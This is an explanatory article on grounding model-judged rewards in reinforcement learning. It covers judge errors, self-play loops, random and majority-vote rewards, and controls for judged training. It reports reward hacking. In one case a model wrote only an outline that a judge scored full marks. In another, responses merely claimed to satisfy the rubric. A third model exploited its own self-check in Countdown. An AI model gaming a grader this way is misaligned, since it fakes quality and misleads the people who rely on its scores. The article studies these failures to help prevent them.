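# Grounding model-judged rewards with checks, reference answers, retrieved evidence and human audits

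## How a judged training loop works and what grounding adds

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a math problem or a piece of code, the scorer can be a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has made models much better at mathematics and programming.

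Most requests have no such test. No program can decide whether a reply about a sore neck is good, so developers use a second language model as the scorer. A *judge* is a model that grades another model's response, with the grade used as the reward. A *checker* is anything that issues a verdict, whether a program, a rule, a judge or a person. *Grounding* means making a reward or a training task depend on evidence that the model in training did not produce.

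### One training step

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria, and three of the criteria for that question. A user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone doubts that it is an emergency and asks how to fix their posture. A response earns nine points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and six for advice to text less and call more. It loses five if it doesn't recommend professional help for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness, or for new numbness. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the positive points available, here fifteen.

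Suppose the model writes eight responses. The responses below are invented; the weights are the real ones.

| Number of responses | What the judge finds | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posture advice, fewer texts, warning | 15 | 1.00 | +2.00 |
| 2 | Posture advice, fewer texts | 10 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 3 | Posture advice, warning | 9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | Fewer texts, warning | 6 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
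| 1 | Posture advice | 4 | 0.27 | −1.67 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and now common in this kind of training:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the complete answer gets an advantage of (1.00 − 0.60) ÷ 0.20 = +2. GRPO assigns that advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in the complete answer therefore becomes more likely, including those in sentences that didn't add to its score.

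Two mechanisms usually limit the size of the change. The first is clipping, which means an update gains nothing by moving a token's probability past a set limit. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system, gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 at the usual setting. The second is a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, though some systems, including DAPO, omit it.

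Now suppose all eight responses score 0.60. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (Implementations put a small floor under the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.) Scores can tie like this whether the responses are all excellent, all useless, or different in ways the judge cannot detect. To avoid such groups, *DAPO* discards prompts that the model always or never gets right and samples more until the batch is full.

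Near-ties cause more trouble. If seven responses score 0.60 and one scores 0.61, the last gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than the complete answer in the table, because the division magnifies the small difference. A judge that gives fractional scores can produce such a gap by accident. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook account, describes a proposal to drop the division, but this weakens the signal from hard questions that only a few responses get right.

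Only score differences within the group therefore affect training. Adding 0.1 to every response's score changes nothing, but a judge that adds 0.1 only to responses that praise themselves trains the model to praise itself.

### Checking errors and reward hacking

A checker makes a *false positive* error when it accepts a bad response and a *false negative* error when it rejects a good one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a rule-based program can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and that superficial cues can sway a judge. *DAPO* rewrote mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, which made parsing errors unlikely.

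Judges can have high error rates. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of verdicts, gave credit wrongly on 10.3% and refused it wrongly on 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused credit wrongly on only 1.0% but gave it wrongly on 37.1%. These percentages are shares of all verdicts, so they are not enough to calculate the Youden index, a common summary of a checker's quality that requires separate error rates for good and bad responses.

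A false negative withholds credit from good work, and if it strikes at random it mostly slows learning down. A repeatable false positive is worse, since the model can learn to supply more of whatever triggers it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

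Noise averages out over many responses, but bias does not. *Reward hacking* occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls.

In one example from Wang, Shi and colleagues, a model had to explain why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting. Late in training, it produced only an outline of an answer, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. In another of their runs, a response that only claimed to meet the rubric criteria scored 1.000, and the judge gave full marks to all eight responses in 41.2% of groups. The responses in those groups could no longer be ranked by rubric score, which removed much of the training signal. The model can learn this behavior without intending to, because when a response happens to contain a sentence the judge rewards, it scores higher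 than others in its group and its tokens become more likely.

A judge that is accurate when tested before training can become inaccurate during training, because its accuracy also depends on the responses it scores, and training changes those. Suppose a judge's only flaw is that it gives full marks to any response ending "this answer meets all the criteria". If one response in a hundred ends that way, the judge is at least 99% accurate before training. But whenever a response with that sentence is grouped with lower-scoring ones without it, the sentence gets a positive advantage. After enough updates, most responses include the sentence, and the judge is wrong most of the time.

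Mahmoud and colleagues measured something close to this by taking the criteria for which the model had gained credit since the previous checkpoint and counting how often all three frontier models rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the frontier models on 92.1% of verdicts, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A more accurate judge evidently helps a good deal. Part of the rise under the weaker judge may have occurred because the model was running out of real improvements to make, leaving mainly the judge's mistakes as a source of new credit. In either case, the rising reward would mislead a trainer.

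A reward is grounded if it changes when the relevant outside fact changes and the response stays the same. For example, if the expected output of a program changes, the verdict on the old answer flips. A judge that reads a claim about a clinical trial but cannot look it up gives the same score whether or not the trial took place. Grounding does not guarantee accuracy, since a parser that rejects "1/2" when the answer key has "0.5" is grounded but wrong. Grounding is useful because the model cannot alter the evidence by writing differently.

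That protection covers only what the evidence bears on, and the strongest evidence exists for the fewest tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank training signals from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, program execution, learned judges, and the model's own confidence or self-agreement. The majority-vote reward, which pays a response for matching the model's other samples, belongs in the last group. Signals lower in the ranking apply to a wider range of tasks.

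### One answer under five checkers

In the sore neck example, a reply might tell the user to hold the phone at eye level, to call instead of texting, and to see a doctor if numbness develops. The same reply might also recommend twisting the head hard until the neck clicks, cite a trial that never took place, and end with a claim that it is complete and medically accurate.

A bare judge reads the question and the reply and returns one number. It will catch a reply about the wrong part of the body, and a capable judge will probably mark down the twisting. But no bare judge can look up the trial, and the closing boast may raise the score. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 150 samples that contained traps based on length, formatting or tone. GPT-5.1 preferred the right response 54% of the time without a rubric and 75% with one. The only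 expense of a bare judge is the computation for one model call per response, but stronger judges cost more. GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, and Mahmoud and colleagues give this as one reason weak judges remain common.

With the rubric, a reply that omits the warning loses five points, however polished it is. But the bad reply could still get fifteen out of fifteen, because none of the three criteria covers dangerous advice or invented evidence. The judge can also misapply the criteria. The first, for example, requires both symptom relief and better posture. Crediting a two-part criterion when only one part was met was the most common failure Mahmoud and colleagues found, accounting for 32.9% of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The main drawback of a rubric is that a person or model has to write criteria for each prompt beforehand.

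With a reference answer, the judge compares the reply with one already known or assumed to be good. If the reference recommends gentle stretches, the violent twist stands out. The judge may still miss the invented trial, because the reference doesn't mention it. Using a reference also adds a risk of false negatives, since sound advice that differs from the reference can score lower. Preparation takes more work than for a bare judge, because each prompt needs a whole answer from a person or a stronger model, and medical answers go out of date.

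A judge with a search tool can look for the trial and find no trace of it, and can compare the twisting with published guidance. This is the first of the five with a real chance of catching the fabrication, but its success depends on what the search returns. A missing record does not prove that a trial never happened, and an unreliable page can support a false claim. Checking what the reply asserts also does not reveal what it leaves out. Searching adds computation and delay, because each response needs several searches and the update has to wait for the slowest.

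A clinician can notice all three faults and also see that the rubric is missing a criterion, which a judge confined to the rubric will not report. Clinicians get tired and disagree, and they too would have to look up the trial. The larger obstacle is the time they would need. Wang, Shi and colleagues used 4,096 responses per batch, eight for each of 512 prompts. At two minutes per response, one person would need about 137 hours to grade a batch, and the runs lasted hundreds of steps. People can therefore review only a sample of the responses during training.

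### Where outside evidence can enter

So far the prompts have come from people, but in a *self-play loop* a model writes them as well. A *proposer* generates tasks and a *solver* answers them; often the same model plays both roles with different instructions. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for code and formal mathematics. The solver makes several attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The proposer receives a reward of one minus the share of attempts that succeed, provided that share is neither zero nor one. If two attempts in eight succeed, the reward is 0.75. The solver would learn nothing from the two excluded cases because all attempts get the same score.

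For open-ended tasks, a judge replaces the program. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the proposer gets a higher reward when the judge's average score for the solver is low, minus a penalty for repetitive tasks. A *task filter* then keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most. A wide spread may mean that the task is at the edge of the solver's ability, or that the judge is erratic. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) has the judge grade both the proposer's questions and the solver's answers, with no ground truth for either.

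Outside evidence can enter such a loop at five points. The first is the choice of tasks. In *SCOPE* (2026), the proposer retrieves documents and writes its tasks from them, which ties the tasks to real material but doesn't ensure good grading of the answers.

The second is the filter. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) run each proposed program twice and admit it only if it executes and gives the same output both times, which removes tasks with no definite answer. Filters also matter for open-ended tasks. Without quality gates, the proposer in *SCOPE* drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to the source document.

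The third is the reward itself, which is separate from the filter. Pu and colleagues can admit only tasks that run properly, then reward the solver either for agreeing with its own other answers or for matching the program's actual output. *SCOPE* grounds the reward more loosely, using a fixed judge that writes a rubric from the source document and scores the response against it.

The judge's own training comes fourth. Chu and colleagues argue that a frozen judge limits how far the solver can improve, because further training yields no signal once the solver satisfies every distinction the judge can draw. They therefore keep training the judge on pairs of responses whose order they assume in advance. The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single pass. These labels remove one kind of circularity because they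 do not come from the judge's own scores. However, they still come from inside the loop, and if an assembled answer is worse than the single-pass one, the label would train the judge to prefer the worse answer. Human comparisons or tasks with known answers would add outside evidence.

The last method is later review, in which people examine a sample of graded responses to correct the scores, estimate the judge's error rate or stop the run. Yu and colleagues propose an automatic version that re-scores random samples at intervals and withholds the batch if the two sets of scores differ too much. Both kinds of review can miss a hack while it is still rare. If a trick appears in 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and the model meanwhile keeps learning from the responses outside the sample.

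## Random and wrong rewards in the Qwen experiments

Rewards unrelated to the quality of a response are a natural baseline for grounded rewards, because they should teach a model nothing useful. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several such rewards on mathematics problems, and one widely used model improved nearly as much as it did with correct rewards.

That model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba built for mathematics and released with open weights. Every run trained it with GRPO on the same problems, with 16 responses to each, and only the reward rule differed. No run penalized the model for drifting from its starting version. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory.

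| Reward | A response scores 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the commonest of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

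Majority answers can be correct, so that gain is less surprising than the three below it. For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the problems on which the majority was wrong. They suspect this reward helped because many wrong answers are close to the right ones and come from mostly sound reasoning, and because a response has to state a readable answer to get any reward.

Neither idea applies to the coin flip. Its bias hardly affected the final result. Even a coin that came up heads one time in a thousand eventually produced a similar gain, although at that rate only about one problem in a batch of 64 has any rewarded response. As expected, a coin that never came up heads changed nothing, because every response received the same reward.

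The gains were mostly limited to Qwen models. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under all the non-random rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models nearly always stayed the same or got worse under the random, wrong-answer and format rewards. The OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers.

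The team also tried two published training methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often didn't improve other models. This was a problem for the field because many papers proposing new rewards had tested them mainly or only on Qwen.

### How a coin flip can change a model

Rewarding answers by coin flip gives an expected update of zero under GRPO, even if the model mostly writes correct answers. Most of the rewarded answers are then correct, but correct answers go unrewarded just as often as they are rewarded. Heads gives a response a positive advantage and tails a negative one, so the upward and downward updates for any given token cancel on average.

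Shao and colleagues argue that clipping breaks this balance. Their system collects 1,024 responses at a time and uses them for eight updates, so the token probabilities have already changed after the first update. The clipping limits lie 20% above and below each token's probability at the time the model wrote the response.

When a token's probability rises past the upper limit, clipping cancels any further push up but lets pushes down through, so on average the probability falls back. Below the lower limit the reverse happens, and on average the probability rises. For a token that started at 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and random updates can carry it past either one. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never corrects it downward but still corrects it upward if it drops below 0.68.

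So over many updates, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely, and the model does more of what it already did. The usual measure of this is *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many continuations and low when it nearly always picks the same ones. In the experiments, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose under random rewards with clipping and stayed roughly level without clipping.

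Whether that helps depends on the habit that gets stronger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in the middle of a solution. It has no means of running the code and makes up the output as well, sometimes to many decimal places. Before training it did this in 65.0% of its responses on MATH-500, and those responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If each style had kept its accuracy, that shift alone would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. (This is only a rough guide, since the problems that the model first solved in words may differ in difficulty from the others.)

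The researchers then induced the habit directly by making every response begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2%. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of its responses but was less accurate with code than without it, so strengthening its dominant habit would not help.

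Code use does not fully explain the gains. When only responses without Python could earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward gave as large a gain on MATH-500 as before. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the model. Correct rewards seem to do more than encourage code, since with them code use rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

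The evidence that clipping is the cause is weaker than the evidence about habits. Shao and colleagues removed clipping's effect in three ways and found no meaningful gain on average. But when they switched clipping off, results varied widely between runs, and some runs reached high accuracy. The other two methods changed the batch sizes so that each set of responses was used for only one update. The model therefore received an eighth as many updates, so it would have changed less regardless of clipping.

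### Whether the model had seen the test

The rival explanation is that the test problems and their solutions were in the model's original training data (contamination). Random rewards would then help the model recall answers it already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0.0% and 2.0%.

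That is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memory produced the gains. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems generated from random numbers and operations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

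The results from *Spurious Rewards* are consistent with this. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, while correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 contest, whose questions are newer than the models, the gains from all the substitute rewards were between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 questions, so differences of a couple of points mean little.

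Contamination and clipping can both contribute to the gains. Wu and colleagues agree that clipping favors likely tokens, but add that on MATH-500 those tokens often spell out a memorized answer. On their ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, so its upper limit is 0.6 and it gets no special protection. However, long sums with decimal answers differ from contest problems in more ways than being new to the model. A habit that helps with geometry may be useless for these sums, so the lack of a gain on them doesn't establish that memorization caused the gain on MATH-500.

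*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that, it argues, switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. This assumes part of what is in dispute, because the model could also start answering correctly by adopting a better method.

Another possible explanation is that the starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse when the question came in the official chat format, which those models had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from training came from getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that putting meaningless placeholder Latin before the question improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default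 prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardized evaluations, and argue that a trained model should at least outscore the original model given a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Clipping, entropy and stronger models

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the same main settings, several times with clipping and several times without. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved and runs with it sometimes declined, nearly the opposite of the earlier result.

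They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio alone doesn't show that clipping is unimportant, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero, while a small push that always goes the same way can add up over hundreds of updates. The training runs are the better evidence, although their results vary so much between runs that chance may have played a part.

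Entropy did consistently fall with clipping and rise without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so the gain doesn't require falling entropy. Falling entropy also doesn't guarantee a gain, because a model that puts most of its probability on wrong solutions can become more confident in them. When Chen and colleagues switched to harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

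Their explanation depends on how strong the model is. If c responses in a group of G are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct responses by an expected c(G − c)/G. With 16 responses, that loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A stronger model therefore loses less, and its training is steadier. But the same formula gives the total advantage that correct responses would get from perfect rewards, so random rewards remove all of the useful signal on average, and a stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain. The explanation accounts better for why random rewards do strong models little harm than for why those models improve.

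The predictions about which models would improve held up. A Llama model trained on outputs from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its updates grew out of control and performance collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be just as contaminated as the larger version, failed to make similar gains, so contamination isn't enough to produce the effect. It is less clear from this experiment whether contamination is necessary, because the researchers report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama model's base and DeepSeek-R1.

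### The same rewards with different prompts and checkpoints

All of these runs trained on mathematics problems. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and gave each response a random score between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another, and its entropy jumped at the first step.

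OLMo 3, which has no comparable bias towards mathematics, got worse with both training sets. With 10,000 mixed prompts, the version already trained to follow instructions collapsed after about 400 steps in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. With 100 mathematics problems, its entropy fell slightly, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%. General knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%, and instruction-following from 79% to 77%.

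Clay and colleagues' OLMo results suggest that the range of prompts determines how far the damage from random rewards spreads, while the model's existing habits help determine whether there is any damage. This is narrower than their conclusion that the effect depends entirely on the prompts. The narrow sets also had a hundredth as many prompts, so the model saw each one far more often. The researchers think this repetition drives the model towards its habits, but the design doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of subject matter.

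In the experiments so far, changing the model also changed the responses that the coin could reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. It used two checkpoints (saved copies) of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens later, after it had begun a stage with more curated and task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to generated arithmetic word problems. Both checkpoints then trained on each set of responses, with the same coin flips attached, in 16 paired runs.

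| Responses written by | Checkpoint in training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both learners trained on the same responses with the same rewards, so the difference must come from something about the learner, not from how many wrong answers the coin flips happened to reward. Leaked test questions can't explain it either, because the problems were synthetic.

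The comparison using the later checkpoint's responses is stronger, because its gain doesn't depend on one run. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, a single run rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounted for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain. The other fifteen runs gained less than half a point on average.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A somewhat later checkpoint still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy under random rewards, as long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model evidently needed a cue for the kind of work to do, but could improve without practicing on real problems. The researchers leave open the possibility that it simply learned to produce its existing reasoning more reliably.

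*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the dispute over the cause open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The case for clipping as the main cause looks weak after the experiments without clipping. Contamination probably explains a good part of the original MATH-500 result, but the results on synthetic problems show that a model can improve under random rewards without contamination. In all of these findings, the model already had the useful behavior before this training, and the reward could strengthen it without identifying right answers.

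### Controls for a judged reward

If a developer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a judge's scores and its MATH-500 accuracy rises by 22 points, the judge might still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, because rewards assigned by coin flip raised accuracy by 21.4 points. Rewards based on the answer key raised it by only 7.7 points more than that. A more informative measure is how much the judge's run improves on a random-reward run with the same model, prompts and number of steps. If the judge gives fractional scores, a good control is to shuffle them among the responses to each prompt, which keeps their spread but removes their connection to what the model wrote. This control can also be used for open-ended writing, where there is no answer key.

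One control run isn't enough, because results with random rewards can vary widely between runs and between checkpoints. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo-2 checkpoint on random rewards in the ordinary way, with fresh responses, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change for each checkpoint ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

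Testing a second model family helps show whether a result is specific to the first, but the second family needs its own control. Llama models seemed unaffected until a distilled one improved under random rewards, and the OLMo results varied between checkpoints. The test problems should also be newer than the model, and the untrained model should get the best available prompt. Otherwise, an apparent gain from training may come from making up for a bad prompt.

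If a judge's rewards still improve the model more than random rewards do under these conditions, they carry some information, though perhaps only that the answer should go in a box. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a format-only reward as a further baseline. Rewards that are partly wrong but right more often than chance are a different case, because they carry information about correctness.

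## Majority-vote rewards and the limits of self-agreement

A majority vote uses no outside evidence either, but unlike a coin flip, it can carry information about correctness. When a model answers the same question many times, the most common answer is often right even if many individual answers are wrong. Developers were already using this to get better answers from finished models through *self-consistency*, a technique that samples several responses and keeps the most common answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) turned the vote into a training reward.

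Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. The program then keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO uses these rewards to update the model. When the question comes up again, the updated model's new responses determine a new label, so the labels can improve as the model does.

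The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 may not come from the votes, since that model also gained a great deal from random rewards in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments. Llama's 15-point gain is stronger evidence for majority voting, because Llama models mostly failed to improve under random rewards in those experiments. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers instead of votes, its accuracy followed nearly the same curve.

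On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most also differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of zero.

That 92% makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose ten of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and fifty give wrong answers that all differ. Fifty of the 64 rewards are correct, or 78%, but the ten matching wrong responses get an advantage of +2.32, while the other 54, including the four right ones, get −0.43.

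### Two questions under repeated votes

Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each. On question A, five responses are right and three give different wrong answers. The five get an advantage of +0.77 and the three get −1.29. On question B, two responses are right, four share a wrong answer, and two give other wrong answers. Now the four get +1 and the two right responses get −1. (Two votes would have been enough to win if the six wrong answers had all been different.)

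He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads when training includes a penalty for drifting from the current model. If the label stays fixed, the optimal update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by a constant k:

new share = k × old share ÷ (k × old share + 1 − old share)

Here k = e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With k = 2, and the vote shares above as the model's starting probabilities, the two questions develop like this:

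| Rounds | A: right answer | B: leading wrong answer | B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 88.9% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 1.5% |

A real update moves only part of the way, so each round would take several steps. But the model ends up almost equally confident on both questions, and nobody could tell from its votes that one of them went wrong. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share. They call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates probability on what the model already preferred.

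Taking more samples doesn't help with question B. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish unlucky sampling from a model that favors the wrong answer as causes of a wrong label. With only two possible answers, the chance that the sampled winner differs from the model's most likely answer is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where m is the number of samples and p is the probability of the right answer. Going from 9 samples to 65 raises the chance of a correct label from 73% to about 95% if p is 60%, but lowers it from 27% to about 5% if p is 40%. Since a wrong majority generally can't be identified from the votes alone, their method only makes updates more cautious on questions with divided votes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

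Some rewards measure the model's confidence directly instead of taking a vote. An entropy reward is higher when the model is more certain of each next token. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely, and a probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. He et al. show that these rewards also sharpen the model, but fail in different ways. Multiplying probabilities favors short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token response gets almost 200 times the reward of a 100-token one. Averaging entropy over the tokens removes that bias but encourages repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty degraded the most slowly.

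In one test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Early gains and later collapse

When He and colleagues trained the same model with majority votes on about 17,000 mathematics problems, it initially matched or beat a run trained with true answers on three contest benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of responses across five kinds of reward, and performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

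Sharpening alone doesn't fully explain this. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to every question, accuracy would level off near that of the initial vote. To fall below that level, the model must abandon right answers that were winning. This could happen if, for example, a single answer spread across questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem would win every vote.

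Whether training stayed stable depended on the size of the training set. He et al. ran 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while correctness fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. Training on the 40 problems of the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) was also stable, and it improved the model's performance on AIME 2024.

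They argue that training on a small set is stable because it changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had drifted half as far from the original as the one trained on 512. A simpler reason may also contribute, which is that a small set soon stops producing updates because every advantage is zero once all responses to a question agree. Under either explanation, training is stable partly because the model learns less.

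He and colleagues even found gains on AIME 2024 and AMC after training on 32 problems chosen because the initial majority answer was wrong. But they trained a Qwen model, and Qwen models have improved under plainly wrong rewards before, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the votes.

He and colleagues also use the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with true answers. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of voting rewards that agree with rewards from the true answers, drops below 1%. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, it came after 14 to 195 steps, and testing all seven models took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them fully. They list the absence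 of ground-truth labels as an advantage, but their definition of reward accuracy requires those labels. With only seven models, differences between the families could also account for much of the correlation.

Another of their experiments based the reward on checking instead of agreement. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25. Finding 25 + 3 × 7 takes some search, but checking it takes only two operations. The model wrote a solution and judged it in response to a second prompt, and its verdict served as the reward. Accuracy rose well above that of a model trained with an entropy reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the model began exploiting its own checking, but recovered and stayed above 50%.

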